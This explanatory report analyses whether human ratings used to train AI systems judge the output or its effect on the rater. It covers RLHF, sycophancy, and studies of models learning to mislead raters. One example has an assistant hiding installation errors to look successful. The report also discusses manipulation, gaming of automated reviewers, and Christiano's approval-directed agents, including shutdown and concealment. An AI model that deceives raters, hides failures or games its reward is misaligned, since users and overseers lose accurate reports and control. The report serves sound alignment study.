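# Rater approval as a criterion for AI outputs: does it judge the output or an effect on the rater?

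## Approval, outcomes and what "local" can mean

Rater approval is the score that a human rater gives, or would give, to an AI system's output. The rater may be a paid annotator, an overseer at the company that builds the system, or the user who asked the question. Developers train chatbots to produce outputs that raters approve of, and some AI safety researchers have proposed that more capable systems should choose their actions by the same criterion.

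Rater approval can be a judgment of the output or a measure of its effect on the rater, depending largely on what it means to call a standard "local". A rater marks a reply soon after reading it, so anything the reply causes later seems not to matter. But reading the reply also affects the rater, and that effect helps determine the mark. A system with high marks may have written good replies, or it may have written replies that incline people to give high marks.

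### How ratings train a language model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that has learnt to continue text from the web. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and gets back George W. Bush, followed by a long run of loosely related scraps of web text. Developers first train the model on example questions and answers until it reliably answers questions, and then they start using ratings.

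Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the method that later work treats as standard. They hired 40 contractors to rank alternative replies to the same prompt. They then trained a second network, the reward model, on rankings for about 33,000 prompts to predict which reply the contractors would prefer. Finally, they had the language model answer about 31,000 prompts, scored its answers with the reward model instead of human raters, and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred answers from the largest resulting model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at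 large.

Fitting the reward model commonly relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. Write $R(x,y)$ for the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_w)}}{e^{R(x,y_w)} + e^{R(x,y_l)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training looks for the $R$ that makes the recorded preferences most probable. The last step looks for a policy $\pi$ (the language model's rule for producing replies) that maximises

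$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the subtracted term grows as the model drifts away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs. Lambert explains why developers want that brake: the reward model is at best a proxy for what they are after, and a model that optimises a proxy too hard gets worse at the real thing.

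$R$ takes only a prompt and a reply as input. In the standard setup, as Lambert describes it, each prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the reply doesn't influence the next prompt, and the episode ends with one score for the whole reply. The reward model stays frozen while the language model trains against it, according to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In production, however, RLHF is an ongoing process in which developers keep renewing the preference data and the reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model's replies thus help to produce the ratings used to train later reward models.

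RLHF is also no longer the only method used at this stage of training. Lambert lists it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Human preference is still used mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to specify as a test.

### The laptop, and three numbers for one reply

Suppose a user asks an adviser, such as a chatbot, whether a laptop can run an editing program. The laptop cannot run it, and the adviser can either say so or falsely reassure the user that it can. The user rates the reply right after reading it, before buying anything.

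*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists user approval among the things OpenAI considers when it sets rewards for ChatGPT, along with correctness, helpfulness and safety. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users than to be straight with them. OpenAI had made several changes at once and doesn't blame the clicks alone, but it thinks they probably made the problem worse.

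Three different quantities are associated with the adviser's reply, and calling them all "reward" causes much confusion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more correct, uses a separate symbol for each.

True value, $R^*$, is how good the reply is by the standard the rater is trying to apply, whether or not the rater can tell. The user wants to know if the program will run, so the false reassurance has a low true value even if it is pleasant to read. People can sometimes judge true value, but Wen and colleagues say that these judgments typically come from experts working without a time limit, often several of them together, which makes them too expensive to collect for every training example.

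The human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the score an actual rater gives under actual conditions, usually alone and in a hurry. Such raters take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. Wen and colleagues cite experiments in which raters approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. The laptop user is less able than most raters to catch the error, because someone who could spot it would probably not have needed to ask.

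The reward model's output, $R^{\text{train}}$, is a prediction of the human rating. Only this number pushes on the language model during training.

A model can exploit the gap between predicted and actual ratings, or the gap between ratings and true value. In an experiment by Singhal and colleagues that Wen and colleagues recount, a model trained to score well on a predictor of upvotes on a question-and-answer site began writing long answers of lower quality. People can discard such answers if they recognise them as bad. When the rating itself is wrong, the rater won't discard the answer, because it has convinced them. A better reward model closes the first gap but not the second, since even a perfect predictor of ratings will reward false reassurance if users reliably do.

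### A proof checker and a profit target

Some scoring rules depend only on the output. A proof checker, for example, is a program that tests whether each line of a purported proof follows by the permitted rules. Its verdict does not depend on the author's reputation or on what people later do with the theorem.

The dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, on the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, explores how far one must go to get such a standard and what one gives up for it. Alice suggests that an AI which only answers questions would be safe. Bob objects that the answers could manipulate the human who reads them, and that even a few bits saying which of two policies is better could steer the future. Alice narrows the proposal until the AI only writes proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance, a verifier turns each proof into a 0 or a 1, and thermite then destroys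 the verifier. Bob grants that this might work but complains that it is now useless, since finding the right theorem is most of the labour. When Alice asks whether the AI could also suggest theorems, his worries return, because a person would again be reading something the AI had written.

A profit target, by contrast, is an outcome criterion, which ranks outputs by the states of the world they bring about. If a shop scores its pricing system by the quarter's profit, nobody can work out the score of a price cut from the cut alone, because it depends on what customers and competitors do afterwards. The system can raise its score by setting sensible prices or, just as well, by misleading customers about what they are buying.

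Researchers already draw a related distinction between feedback on the process and feedback on the outcome. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) applies it to systems that write out their reasoning, where a grader can assess the steps or only the final answer. The distinction does not settle what approval is because, as the paper notes, a person who grades a step may be judging that step or deferring to an evaluation of the result it led to.

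### Three senses of "local"

The following labels are this report's own. A score is *local in input* if one can compute it from the prompt and the output alone. It is *local in time* if it does not depend on anything that happens after the rating. It is *local in incentive* if a system cannot raise it by changing anything outside the output.

The incentive sense builds on *Agent Incentives* (2021), which says a system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it would use its decision to control that variable as a means to a higher score. The paper's example is a program that recommends articles. When the program is scored on actual clicks, it has a control incentive over its users' opinions, because changing them can bring more clicks. In another design the score comes from *predicted* clicks, so changing users' opinions does not raise it, although the program still has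 reason to pick articles with high predicted clicks. A score is local in incentive when the system has no control incentive over anything beyond its own output.

The proof checker is local in all three senses, provided the system cannot access the machine that runs it. The profit target is not local in any of them. Three other cases show that each sense can hold without the other two.

| Scoring rule | Local in input | Local in time | Local in incentive |
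|---|---|---|---|
| Chess move, with points for later captures | yes | no | no |
| User's rating of the laptop reply, on reading | no | yes | no |
| Rain forecast, marked again the next day | no | no | yes |

Suppose a prompt contains a chess position and the full code of a deterministic chess program. The system makes one move and immediately gets a mark for its legality. Two copies of the program then finish the game, and the system gets another point for each piece its side captures. Anyone with the prompt and the move could work out the total immediately, but it includes captures that come long after the first mark, and the move earns those points by changing the board. The example is contrived, because a score that needs no outside facts will rarely depend on the future.

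In the forecast case, the system gets one score tonight for stating a probability of rain in the required form and another tomorrow for accuracy. The accuracy score depends on a later fact about the world, but it is still local in incentive because the wording of the forecast can't affect whether it rains. If the system also controlled a cloud-seeding aeroplane, the accuracy score would no longer be local in incentive, even under the same rule. Whether a score is local in incentive depends on what the system can affect as well as on the scoring rule.

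In the laptop example, the user's rating is local in time, because it doesn't change if the program fails to start next week. It is not local in input, because it depends on what this user happens to know. A user with the specifications open in another window would rate the reassurance lower. It is also not local in incentive, because the reassurance is rated well for changing what the user believes. A rating can therefore be unaffected by every later consequence and still reward an effect on the world, in this case a change in the rater's beliefs.

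*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction about training. It studies myopic optimisation, which trains each step only on its own reward. By its analysis, this removes the incentive that an ordinary reinforcement learner has to control later states and rewards. The myopic learner still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well, because that approval determines its present reward.

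A frozen reward model is harder to classify. When it scores a single reply to a single prompt, it is local in input and time, and also in incentive if the system cannot tamper with it. No rater is present, so the reply cannot change a rater's beliefs. But developers trained the model on ratings from people whose beliefs did change, and Wen and colleagues point out that its predictions inherit the weaknesses of those ratings. A reassuring reply can therefore score well even when no rater reads it.

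### Why the classification matters

AI safety researchers are wary of outcome criteria because a capable system might search for unintended ways to satisfy them. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the standard example. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it considers cocaine. They then penalise the AI for forcibly administering any such drug, so it plans to have a separate machine do it, then considers paying humans to do it, and then considers an advertising campaign to get people to take the drug voluntarily. Each penalty rules out only the plans the programmers thought of, and the AI's next-best plan is a slight variation that the penalty doesn't cover.

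According to Arbital, this happens only when the set of options is too large and varied for anyone to list the plans similar to a bad one, and the programmers can't say exactly what they value. A chess program avoids the problem because checkmate has an exact definition, but most of what people want from an assistant has no such definition.

Approval was attractive partly because, if it really is a standard for the action alone, there is no distant outcome for a search to reach by an unintended route. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2022 OpenAI paper, had earlier proposed the agents described in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. They would take whatever action an overseer would rate highest instead of pursuing a goal, and he expected them to fail gracefully when their designers made mistakes.

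Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI alignment, discuss this in the comments under Arbital's page on blocked strategies. Christiano thinks that maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties is so plainly hopeless that reasonable people will build something else. Yudkowsky suggests that they disagree about whether advanced agents will either be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thinks they will, and guesses that Christiano would say no because approval agents are not like that. He bets that approval agents will turn out to be like that once someone spells out the architecture. His "anything" covers ratings as well as states of the world. The possible replies to the laptop question form a rich space, and false ones are among those that a user might rate highest. RLHF does not search that space exhaustively, and its penalty for drift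 keeps the model near its starting point, so the worry applies to it to a degree that increases as the optimisation gets stronger.

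## How the rater's mind enters the score

The argument that approval partly measures an effect on the rater has four premises:

1. A rating is an event in a person.
2. The output is one of the causes of that event.
3. Better work can raise the rating, and so can a better impression of the same work.
4. Optimisation favours whichever raises the rating more cheaply.

If these premises hold, training on approval ranks outputs partly by their effect on the rater's mind. The premises concern only a scoring rule and a search for outputs that score well. They don't require a system to want approval or plan for it.

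### Scoring what one can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put the first two premises into mathematics. In their model, a person compares two runs of an AI system. Each run is a sequence of states $\vec{s}$ with a true return $G(\vec{s})$, which adds up how good the states are. The person sees only some observations $\vec{o}$ and forms a belief $B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})$ about which run $\vec{s}'$ lies behind them. If a given run always produces the same observations, the person in effect scores it at

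$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}')$$

The right-hand side depends on the actual run only through $\vec{o}$, so two runs that look the same get the same score, however much their true returns differ. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$ and rewards a policy for how good its runs look.

In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers by typing commands. When an installation fails, the assistant can let the error message appear or hide it. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install anything. If the user interprets clean logs optimistically, the assistant gets a higher score by hiding the error than by showing it.

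Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must engage in deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the rater overestimate its performance more than the truly best policy would. In overjustification, it sacrifices some real performance so that the rater underestimates the policy less. An assistant overjustifies when it pads its logs with needless detail to show how hard it worked.

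The gap disappears in a case they call unrealistic, where the person knows the system's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its environment. Such a person could give correct feedback without observing anything. The gap therefore requires that the rater's beliefs can be wrong and that the output can affect the error. The model assumes that observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the AI's actions, so it leaves out one obvious way to affect the error, which is for the AI to tell the person how things went. With the laptop question, the reply is most of the user's evidence.

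Better work often makes a better impression too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tried to separate the two by varying tone. They told chatbots to write either assertively, as if they knew the topic very well, or cautiously, as if they didn't, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked errors. Because the instructions might also have changed the number of real errors, the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. They found that the crowdworkers had missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive replies.

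Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score at 0.68, though good replies may simply sound more assertive. In a separate analysis, a refusal to answer lowered the overall score the most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Factual errors are harder to notice than refusals. Although the chatbots were from 2023, the weakness was in how readers judged the replies.

In RLHF, the penalty for drift gives "more cheaply" a fairly exact meaning. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

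$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

A reply that the starting model already gives fairly often can become common with a small score advantage, while one it almost never gives needs a large advantage. A model trained on web text can usually produce a confident tone but may rarely produce the right answer to a hard question. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that an AI system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, since its reward usually depends on what people do.

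### The laptop example in numbers

The numbers here are invented to show how the premises combine for the laptop question, where the true answer is no. After reading the reply, the user checks the laptop's specification with probability $q$ and then gives a score from 1 to 5. The true reply is disappointing, so it earns 3 unchecked, but it earns 5 if the user checks and finds that it was right. The false reassurance earns 5 unchecked and 1 checked. The expected scores are

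$$\text{true: } 3(1-q) + 5q = 3 + 2q \qquad \text{false: } 5(1-q) + q = 5 - 4q$$

and the false reply wins whenever $q$ is below 1/3.

| Chance that the user checks | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reply | 3.4 | 3.67 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| False reply | 4.2 | 3.67 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Suppose a plainly worded reply leaves the user's chance of checking, $q$, at 0.5. The true reply then earns 4.0 and the false one 3.0, so the right answer gets the higher score. Now suppose the false reply has a confident tone, which lowers $q$ to 0.2. It earns 4.2, more than the plain true reply. The false reply is no more accurate, and the whole gain of 1.2 points comes from the user being less likely to check the specification.

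The same tone would lower the true reply's score to 3.4, since that reply does better when the user checks. A false reply therefore scores higher when it sounds confident, and a true one when it invites the user to check. If adding a link to the specification raised $q$ to 0.7, the true reply would score 4.4, again higher than the false one. Which reply scores higher depends on which ways of influencing the user the search happens to find.

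Even a lead of 0.2 can matter a good deal once a model trains on it. By the formula above, it multiplies the odds of the false reply against the true one by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is about 1.2 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Hosking and colleagues found that raters catch fewer errors in assertive text, which supports a fall in $q$ but doesn't show how large it is.

### Drawing the incentive

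*Agent Incentives* provides a notation for such cases, the causal influence diagram. Its nodes are joined by arrows that never form a loop, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The decision node represents what the system chooses, the utility node represents what training maximises, and the structure nodes represent everything else.

In the laptop example, the reply is the decision and the rating is the utility. Arrows run from the reply to whether the user checks, from checking to the user's belief about the laptop, and from that belief to the rating. Another arrow runs directly from the reply to the belief, because the user reads the reply. The laptop's real capability also has an arrow to the belief, because it determines what a check finds. No arrow runs from the reply to the laptop's real capability.

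The diagram also allows an exact definition of a control incentive. Let $S$ be the score that a policy earns, and let $o$ be what the system observes before it chooses. Let $S(X \leftarrow d)$ be the score the same policy would earn if $X$ alone behaved as though the system had made some other choice $d$, with the actual choice otherwise unchanged. The system has a control incentive over $X$ if every policy with the highest expected score satisfies

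$$\mathbb{E}[S(X \leftarrow d) \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[S \mid o]$$

If the system can give only the plain true reply or the confident false one, the false reply is optimal, with an expected score of 4.2. If the user checked the false reply as often as the true one, with probability 0.5, its expected score would fall to 3.0. Because this changes the score, the system has a control incentive over whether the user checks.

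*Agent Incentives* also proves that a diagram allows such an incentive over $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Checking and belief both lie on such a path. The laptop's real capability does not, because the reply can't change it, and neither does the user's purchase next week, because it comes after the rating. The incentive is therefore limited to what lies between the reply and the rating. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in *MONA* that myopic training leaves this path in place.

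The path alone doesn't show how strong the incentive is or whether it favours honesty, since the arrows would be the same if nearly every user checked and the true reply won easily. An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may not pursue an incentive if its data is limited or its training insufficient, and that training can settle on a strategy that is only locally best.

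### A proof checker is a physical process too

The argument may seem too broad, because it could also apply to proof checking. A proof checker runs on a chip, the proof changes the contents of the chip's memory, and those contents determine the verdict. A diagram of proof checking would also have a path from the output through part of the world to the score. If such a path is enough to make approval a measure of effects, then proof checking measures effects too, and no scoring rule is "local".

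Causation alone doesn't distinguish a proof checker's verdict from a user's rating of a false reassurance, but locality in input does. The rules and the text settle whether a proof is valid, so anyone can work out the correct verdict without examining the checker's chip. If a fault made one machine accept a bad proof, a second machine would reject it, and everyone would agree that the first was broken. No comparable rule settles how a user will rate the false reassurance. The rating depends on whether that user checks the claim, and a second user might fall for the same tone. Locality in time doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both verdicts are given before anything else happens.

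The incentive sense gives a similar answer. If a proof checker works correctly, a system can get a better verdict only by submitting a better proof. If the checker has an exploitable bug, the system can exploit that instead, and the checker is no longer local in incentive. A rater's trust in a confident tone works like such a bug, except that it is a normal part of how people read. Raters and checkers therefore differ only in degree. A user who looked up the specification every time would give the true reply 5 and the false one 1, whatever the tone, and would be almost as good as a proof checker for this question.

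### A frozen reward model has no mind in the loop

During most RLHF training, a frozen reward model scores the outputs and no person reads them. The model has no beliefs that a reply could change, at least in the sense that matters for a user, and its score can be local in all three senses. One could conclude that the argument applies only to live raters.

That conclusion is correct about incentives, because the reply affects the predicted rating without changing the user's beliefs. But the ranking of replies can stay the same. In the laptop example, a reward model that accurately predicted the average ratings would give the confident false reply 4.2 and the plain true one 4.0, and the language model would learn from those scores just as it would from the users' own ratings.

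*Agent Incentives* describes its own version of this remedy, a program that recommends articles and is scored on predicted clicks. The predictor must estimate what the original user would click, excluding the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. The paper suggests training it on posts offered one at a time. That works for earlier posts, but it can't remove a reply's effect on the person rating it, which is already in the reward model's training data.

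Wen and colleagues add that a model that learns to exploit the predictor may also exploit people, though this is harder than fooling the predictor alone, because the model never observes human ratings during training and a trick that works on the predictor must also work on people.

Automated reviewers of scientific papers show that a scorer can reward presentation even when no human reads the text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yang and colleagues kept each paper's evidence fixed and repeatedly rewrote its presentation in response to an AI reviewer's feedback. The method succeeded 75.1% of the time across three reviewer models and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. In another experiment it describes, Dycke and Gurevych made 391 edits to 133 accepted papers that broke the support for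 a scientific claim. The AI reviewers they tested gave scores that did not differ significantly from those they gave after harmless edits. Reward models also score text without a person reading it, but these reviewers are not reward models, so the figures don't transfer to RLHF.

### Two descriptions of one function

The dispute may be only about words. If a fixed function gives 4.2 to one text and 4.0 to another, one person can call each number a property of the text, and another can call it a prediction of how readers will react. They agree about every score, so no further text could show which of them is right. The diagrams raise a similar problem because, as Carroll and colleagues warn, the choice of nodes can be ambiguous. Someone who left out the user's belief and drew a single arrow from reply to rating would find no incentive to influence that belief.

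However a live rating is described, we can test whether it is local in input by keeping the reply the same and changing the rater. A user who has the specification open will rate the false reassurance lower, so the score is not local in input. A reply that makes the user less likely to check also raises its score by changing something outside the text, even if the diagram omits it.

For a frozen function, the worry is largely justified, because its scores don't change with the user and both descriptions are true. But a reward model trained on ratings can be local in all three senses and still rank texts by what they tend to do to readers. Similarly, "poisonous" is a property of a substance, and a chemist might predict it from the molecule alone, but ranking substances by how poisonous they are means ranking them by what they do to bodies. The descriptions also differ once developers collect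 new ratings, because the function then changes with the readers' habits, while the validity of a proof stays the same.

### Informing and manipulating

The true reply also changes the user's mind. Someone who hoped the laptop would run the program learns that it won't, which is the point of asking. So an effect on the rater is not a fault in itself.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines influence by comparing how a person's values change as they interact with a system with how those values would have changed if the system had done nothing. By its definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence when every optimal policy makes the person's values change differently than they would have otherwise. A similar test for beliefs would count both the true reply and the false one as influence, and would not distinguish legitimate influence from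 illegitimate.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion and with coercion, but they disagree on what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups: manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One influential account defines it as hidden influence. That fits misdirection well, but people also commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulation, and those are hard to miss.

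AI research has inherited both the contrast between rational persuasion and manipulation and the disagreement about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest, rational argument that leads people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. It also says that researchers dispute how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy.

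Checking the laptop replies is a workable way to test them. It raises the true reply's score from 3 to 5 and lowers the false one's from 5 to 1, so the true reply informs the user, while the false one scores well only if the user doesn't check. But the test can miss the effects of framing and omission. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and the encyclopedia cites some evidence that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the first. Both descriptions would pass a check. A reply that truthfully said the laptop had enough memory but left out that its graphics card was too weak would also pass if the user checked only the memory.

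The rating doesn't include the result of this imperfect test. Suppose the true reply comes with its link to the specification, so $q$ is 0.7, and earns 4.4. A false reply whose tone lowered $q$ to 0.15 would also earn $5 - 4 \times 0.15 = 4.4$. The user probably checked the first reply but probably not the second, and a training process that receives only the score treats them alike.

To tell the replies apart, someone has to know what changed and why the rater responded. Wang and colleagues recommend comparisons that hold the content fixed and vary only the presentation, but they caution that even these aren't enough on their own, because a clearer explanation can raise a score without any new evidence. Intent is a further complication, because a definition that requires deliberate subversion might not cover a model that learned its confident tone in training without any plan to mislead.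 The user would still believe the same falsehood and give the same rating.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately controlling it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They try to remove an agent's incentive to control such things, but the agent may still change a person's beliefs as a side effect. This is safe only if the beliefs are stable enough that unplanned influence rarely does harm. The approach suits an adviser better than a ban on influence would, because an adviser that changed no beliefs would be useless. An adviser's reply should change the user's beliefs without being selected for how that change affects the score. An ordinary rating can't ensure this, because it depends on the beliefs the user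 has after reading.

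## Christiano's approval-directed agents

Christiano's 2014 proposal relies on a much stronger judge than a hurried user rating a reply about laptops. Most writers on AI safety at the time expected capable machines to pursue goals and asked how to make those goals agreeable to people, but Christiano asked whether a machine could do without a goal.

### Arthur, Hugh and a chess move

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano calls the agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. If $r_H(a)$ is the rating Hugh would arrive at for action $a$, the rule is

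$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[r_H(a)]$$

The expectation is taken over Arthur's uncertainty about Hugh's verdict. In the easiest case Christiano considers, Arthur contains a system that can assign probabilities to ordinary sentences. For each action, the system estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

Chess shows how an approval-directed agent differs from one with a goal. Say a queen sacrifice wins by force in twenty moves, but Hugh would still think it a blunder after an afternoon at the board and would rather castle. A program whose goal is to win would sacrifice the queen, but Arthur castles even if it has calculated the win. If Hugh is the stronger player, Arthur may fail to predict that Hugh would find the sacrifice. The weaker of the two therefore limits how well Arthur plays.

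Hugh still considers outcomes, because Christiano tells him to rate an action higher if he expects better consequences from it. He prefers castling because he thinks it will help to win the game. But the rating is local in time, since it depends only on his forecast and not on what happens later. Castling keeps its higher rating even if it loses, and even though the sacrifice would have won.

Christiano later grouped this design with two others as "act-based agents" in another essay on Arbital. One of the others imitates what the user would tell it to do, and the other learns which actions the user would prefer it to take. All three work from the user's short-term, or "narrow", preferences. He admits that it's hard to say what makes a preference narrow. A chess player can have preferences about the move, about keeping a bishop, about winning, about the respect a win would bring to a research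 team, and about living a fulfilling life. Preferences can also be narrower than the move and concern each step of the thinking that produces it. Christiano doesn't know at which of these scales mistakes stop being recoverable.

### How Hugh is supposed to keep up

One objection is that if Arthur can't play better than Hugh can judge, Hugh might as well play the game himself. Christiano replies on Arbital that the Hugh in the rule is hypothetical. One real Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at his leisure, and the hypothetical Hugh can think about each move for longer than any real player could. The hypothetical Hugh can also have powerful computers, many assistants and even hindsight, though hindsight would bring actual outcomes back into the rating.

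Hugh can also rate smaller decisions, such as which lines of play the program explores, and let those determine the final move. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second, and Hugh would have endorsed each one after long thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

Christiano also intends the overseer to improve. Arthur could advise Hugh while Hugh rates, help him define a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor. On Arbital, Christiano writes that people who use act-based agents need to be roughly the intellectual peers of those systems, though it would be fine if a person took a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds. He offers this as a temporary arrangement that might last until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it is now.

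Christiano later developed training methods for this joint growth, known as iterated distillation and amplification. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects those methods as too weak but tries to rescue the idea of approval-direction. The post also illustrates how hard the limit on Arthur can be. An AI that is inventing new nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase made up for the post. A learned stand-in for the present overseer can't rate that plan because the overseer doesn't know what the words mean. The limit therefore matters most on the problems where people would most want a more capable machine.

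### What Hugh needs to know

In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year after the first essay, Christiano argues that judging an action is easier than judging a future. A person evaluating a whole future might have to consider billions of years and societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers, and would probably have to become radically wiser first. To evaluate an AI system's action well enough to guide the system, a person needs to know everything it knows, but nothing more.

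Christiano gives the example of a diamond in one of two boxes. If the evidence makes box A 70% likely, and Hugh has at least as much evidence as Arthur and at least as much time to think, Hugh will prefer A. Arthur then does as well by predicting Hugh's opinion as by predicting where the diamond is. The diamond may still be in B, but Arthur has no way to know that.

The argument depends on Hugh having all of Arthur's evidence. If Arthur has noticed a scratch on box B and Hugh hasn't, Hugh's opinion is a worse guide than Arthur's own. Christiano says a key question is whether people, with help from AI assistants, can understand everything their AI systems understand.

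Arthur can also choose badly when Hugh knows more than it does. In an example from the first essay on Arbital, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01. Arthur therefore drives, although the gain is small and the possible loss is enormous.

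Christiano suggests two fixes. Hugh could reserve a high rating for cases where Arthur knew the bridge was safe, or he could make his ratings reflect the stakes. For example, he could give 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, 1 for crossing one that holds, and 0.999 for waiting. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur now waits. This changes how Hugh turns his preferences into ratings, but not the preferences themselves or how well Arthur predicts him.

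### Why mistakes might be mild

The main safety argument is that designers' mistakes should be easier to notice and correct. An AI with a slightly wrong goal pursues it with all its ability and has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. If the designers instead mistakenly specified an apathetic Hugh, who evaluates actions only superficially, Christiano expects that Arthur would behave "lackadaisically" and people would quickly notice and fix the problem. He makes an exception for a Hugh who deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake.

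That exception seems too narrow, given an example from Lang and colleagues in which an assistant can hide the error message when a driver installation fails. If Arthur is that assistant and an apathetic Hugh glances at the logs, Hugh will rate clean logs highest. Arthur predicts this and hides the error, although Hugh never meant to approve of concealment. This behaviour is still lax, and nothing like an AI fighting its owners, but people won't necessarily notice it quickly.

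The case for correction is stronger. Christiano considers an agent whose users have firmly told it to shut down, but which calculates that it could serve them better by continuing to run. It shuts down if the users would rate that action highest. *Abstract approval-direction* also discusses Yudkowsky's example of an AI that disassembles its user's brain to learn what the user wants. Christiano says on Arbital that an AI needs no great intelligence to predict that the user won't approve of this plan. The designers also don't need a perfect decision theory in advance, because Hugh will give a low rating to any recognisably repugnant action that their current theory recommends.

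On Arbital, Christiano pictures the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with a "massive crater" of good enough interpretations around the right one. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate the user, and this behavior eventually leads it to the right interpretation.

### Yudkowsky's and Carey's objections to the crater

In a comment under his own essay, Christiano reports an objection from Yudkowsky. A system that learns to predict a human might generalise that the human approves of whatever maximises expected utility, but with a notion of utility that differs from the human's. Killing the users might be the best action by that notion, and the system would then predict approval for an action that its users would hate.

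Christiano is "not impressed". The forecast is comically bad to a human, so he thinks the dispute is about how hard it is for a machine to notice that the forecast is bad, or at least uncertain. He allows that noticing this may look easy to us partly because we are humans predicting humans. He adds that his reply doesn't capture his whole position.

Current language models readily predict that people object to being killed, which supports Christiano's view for actions that anyone could recognise. But Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating rather than a typical one, and a predictor that is right about nearly all actions can still be badly wrong about the one Arthur takes.

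Ryan Carey makes this point in another comment on the same Arbital essay. He accepts the crater if the AI draws its actions from something like the range of things people do. But he thinks an AI that optimises over all possible actions will still run into maxima that nobody foresaw, and that some could be catastrophic. His example of the safer approach is quantilising, in which the AI samples at random from, say, the best-rated 1% of the actions a human might take, instead of choosing the top-rated one.

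Suppose one in a million human actions in some situation would be disastrous, and Hugh's predictor mistakenly rates those actions highest. Sampling from the top 1% makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was, so the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000, whereas Arthur's rule is certain to pick a disastrous action.

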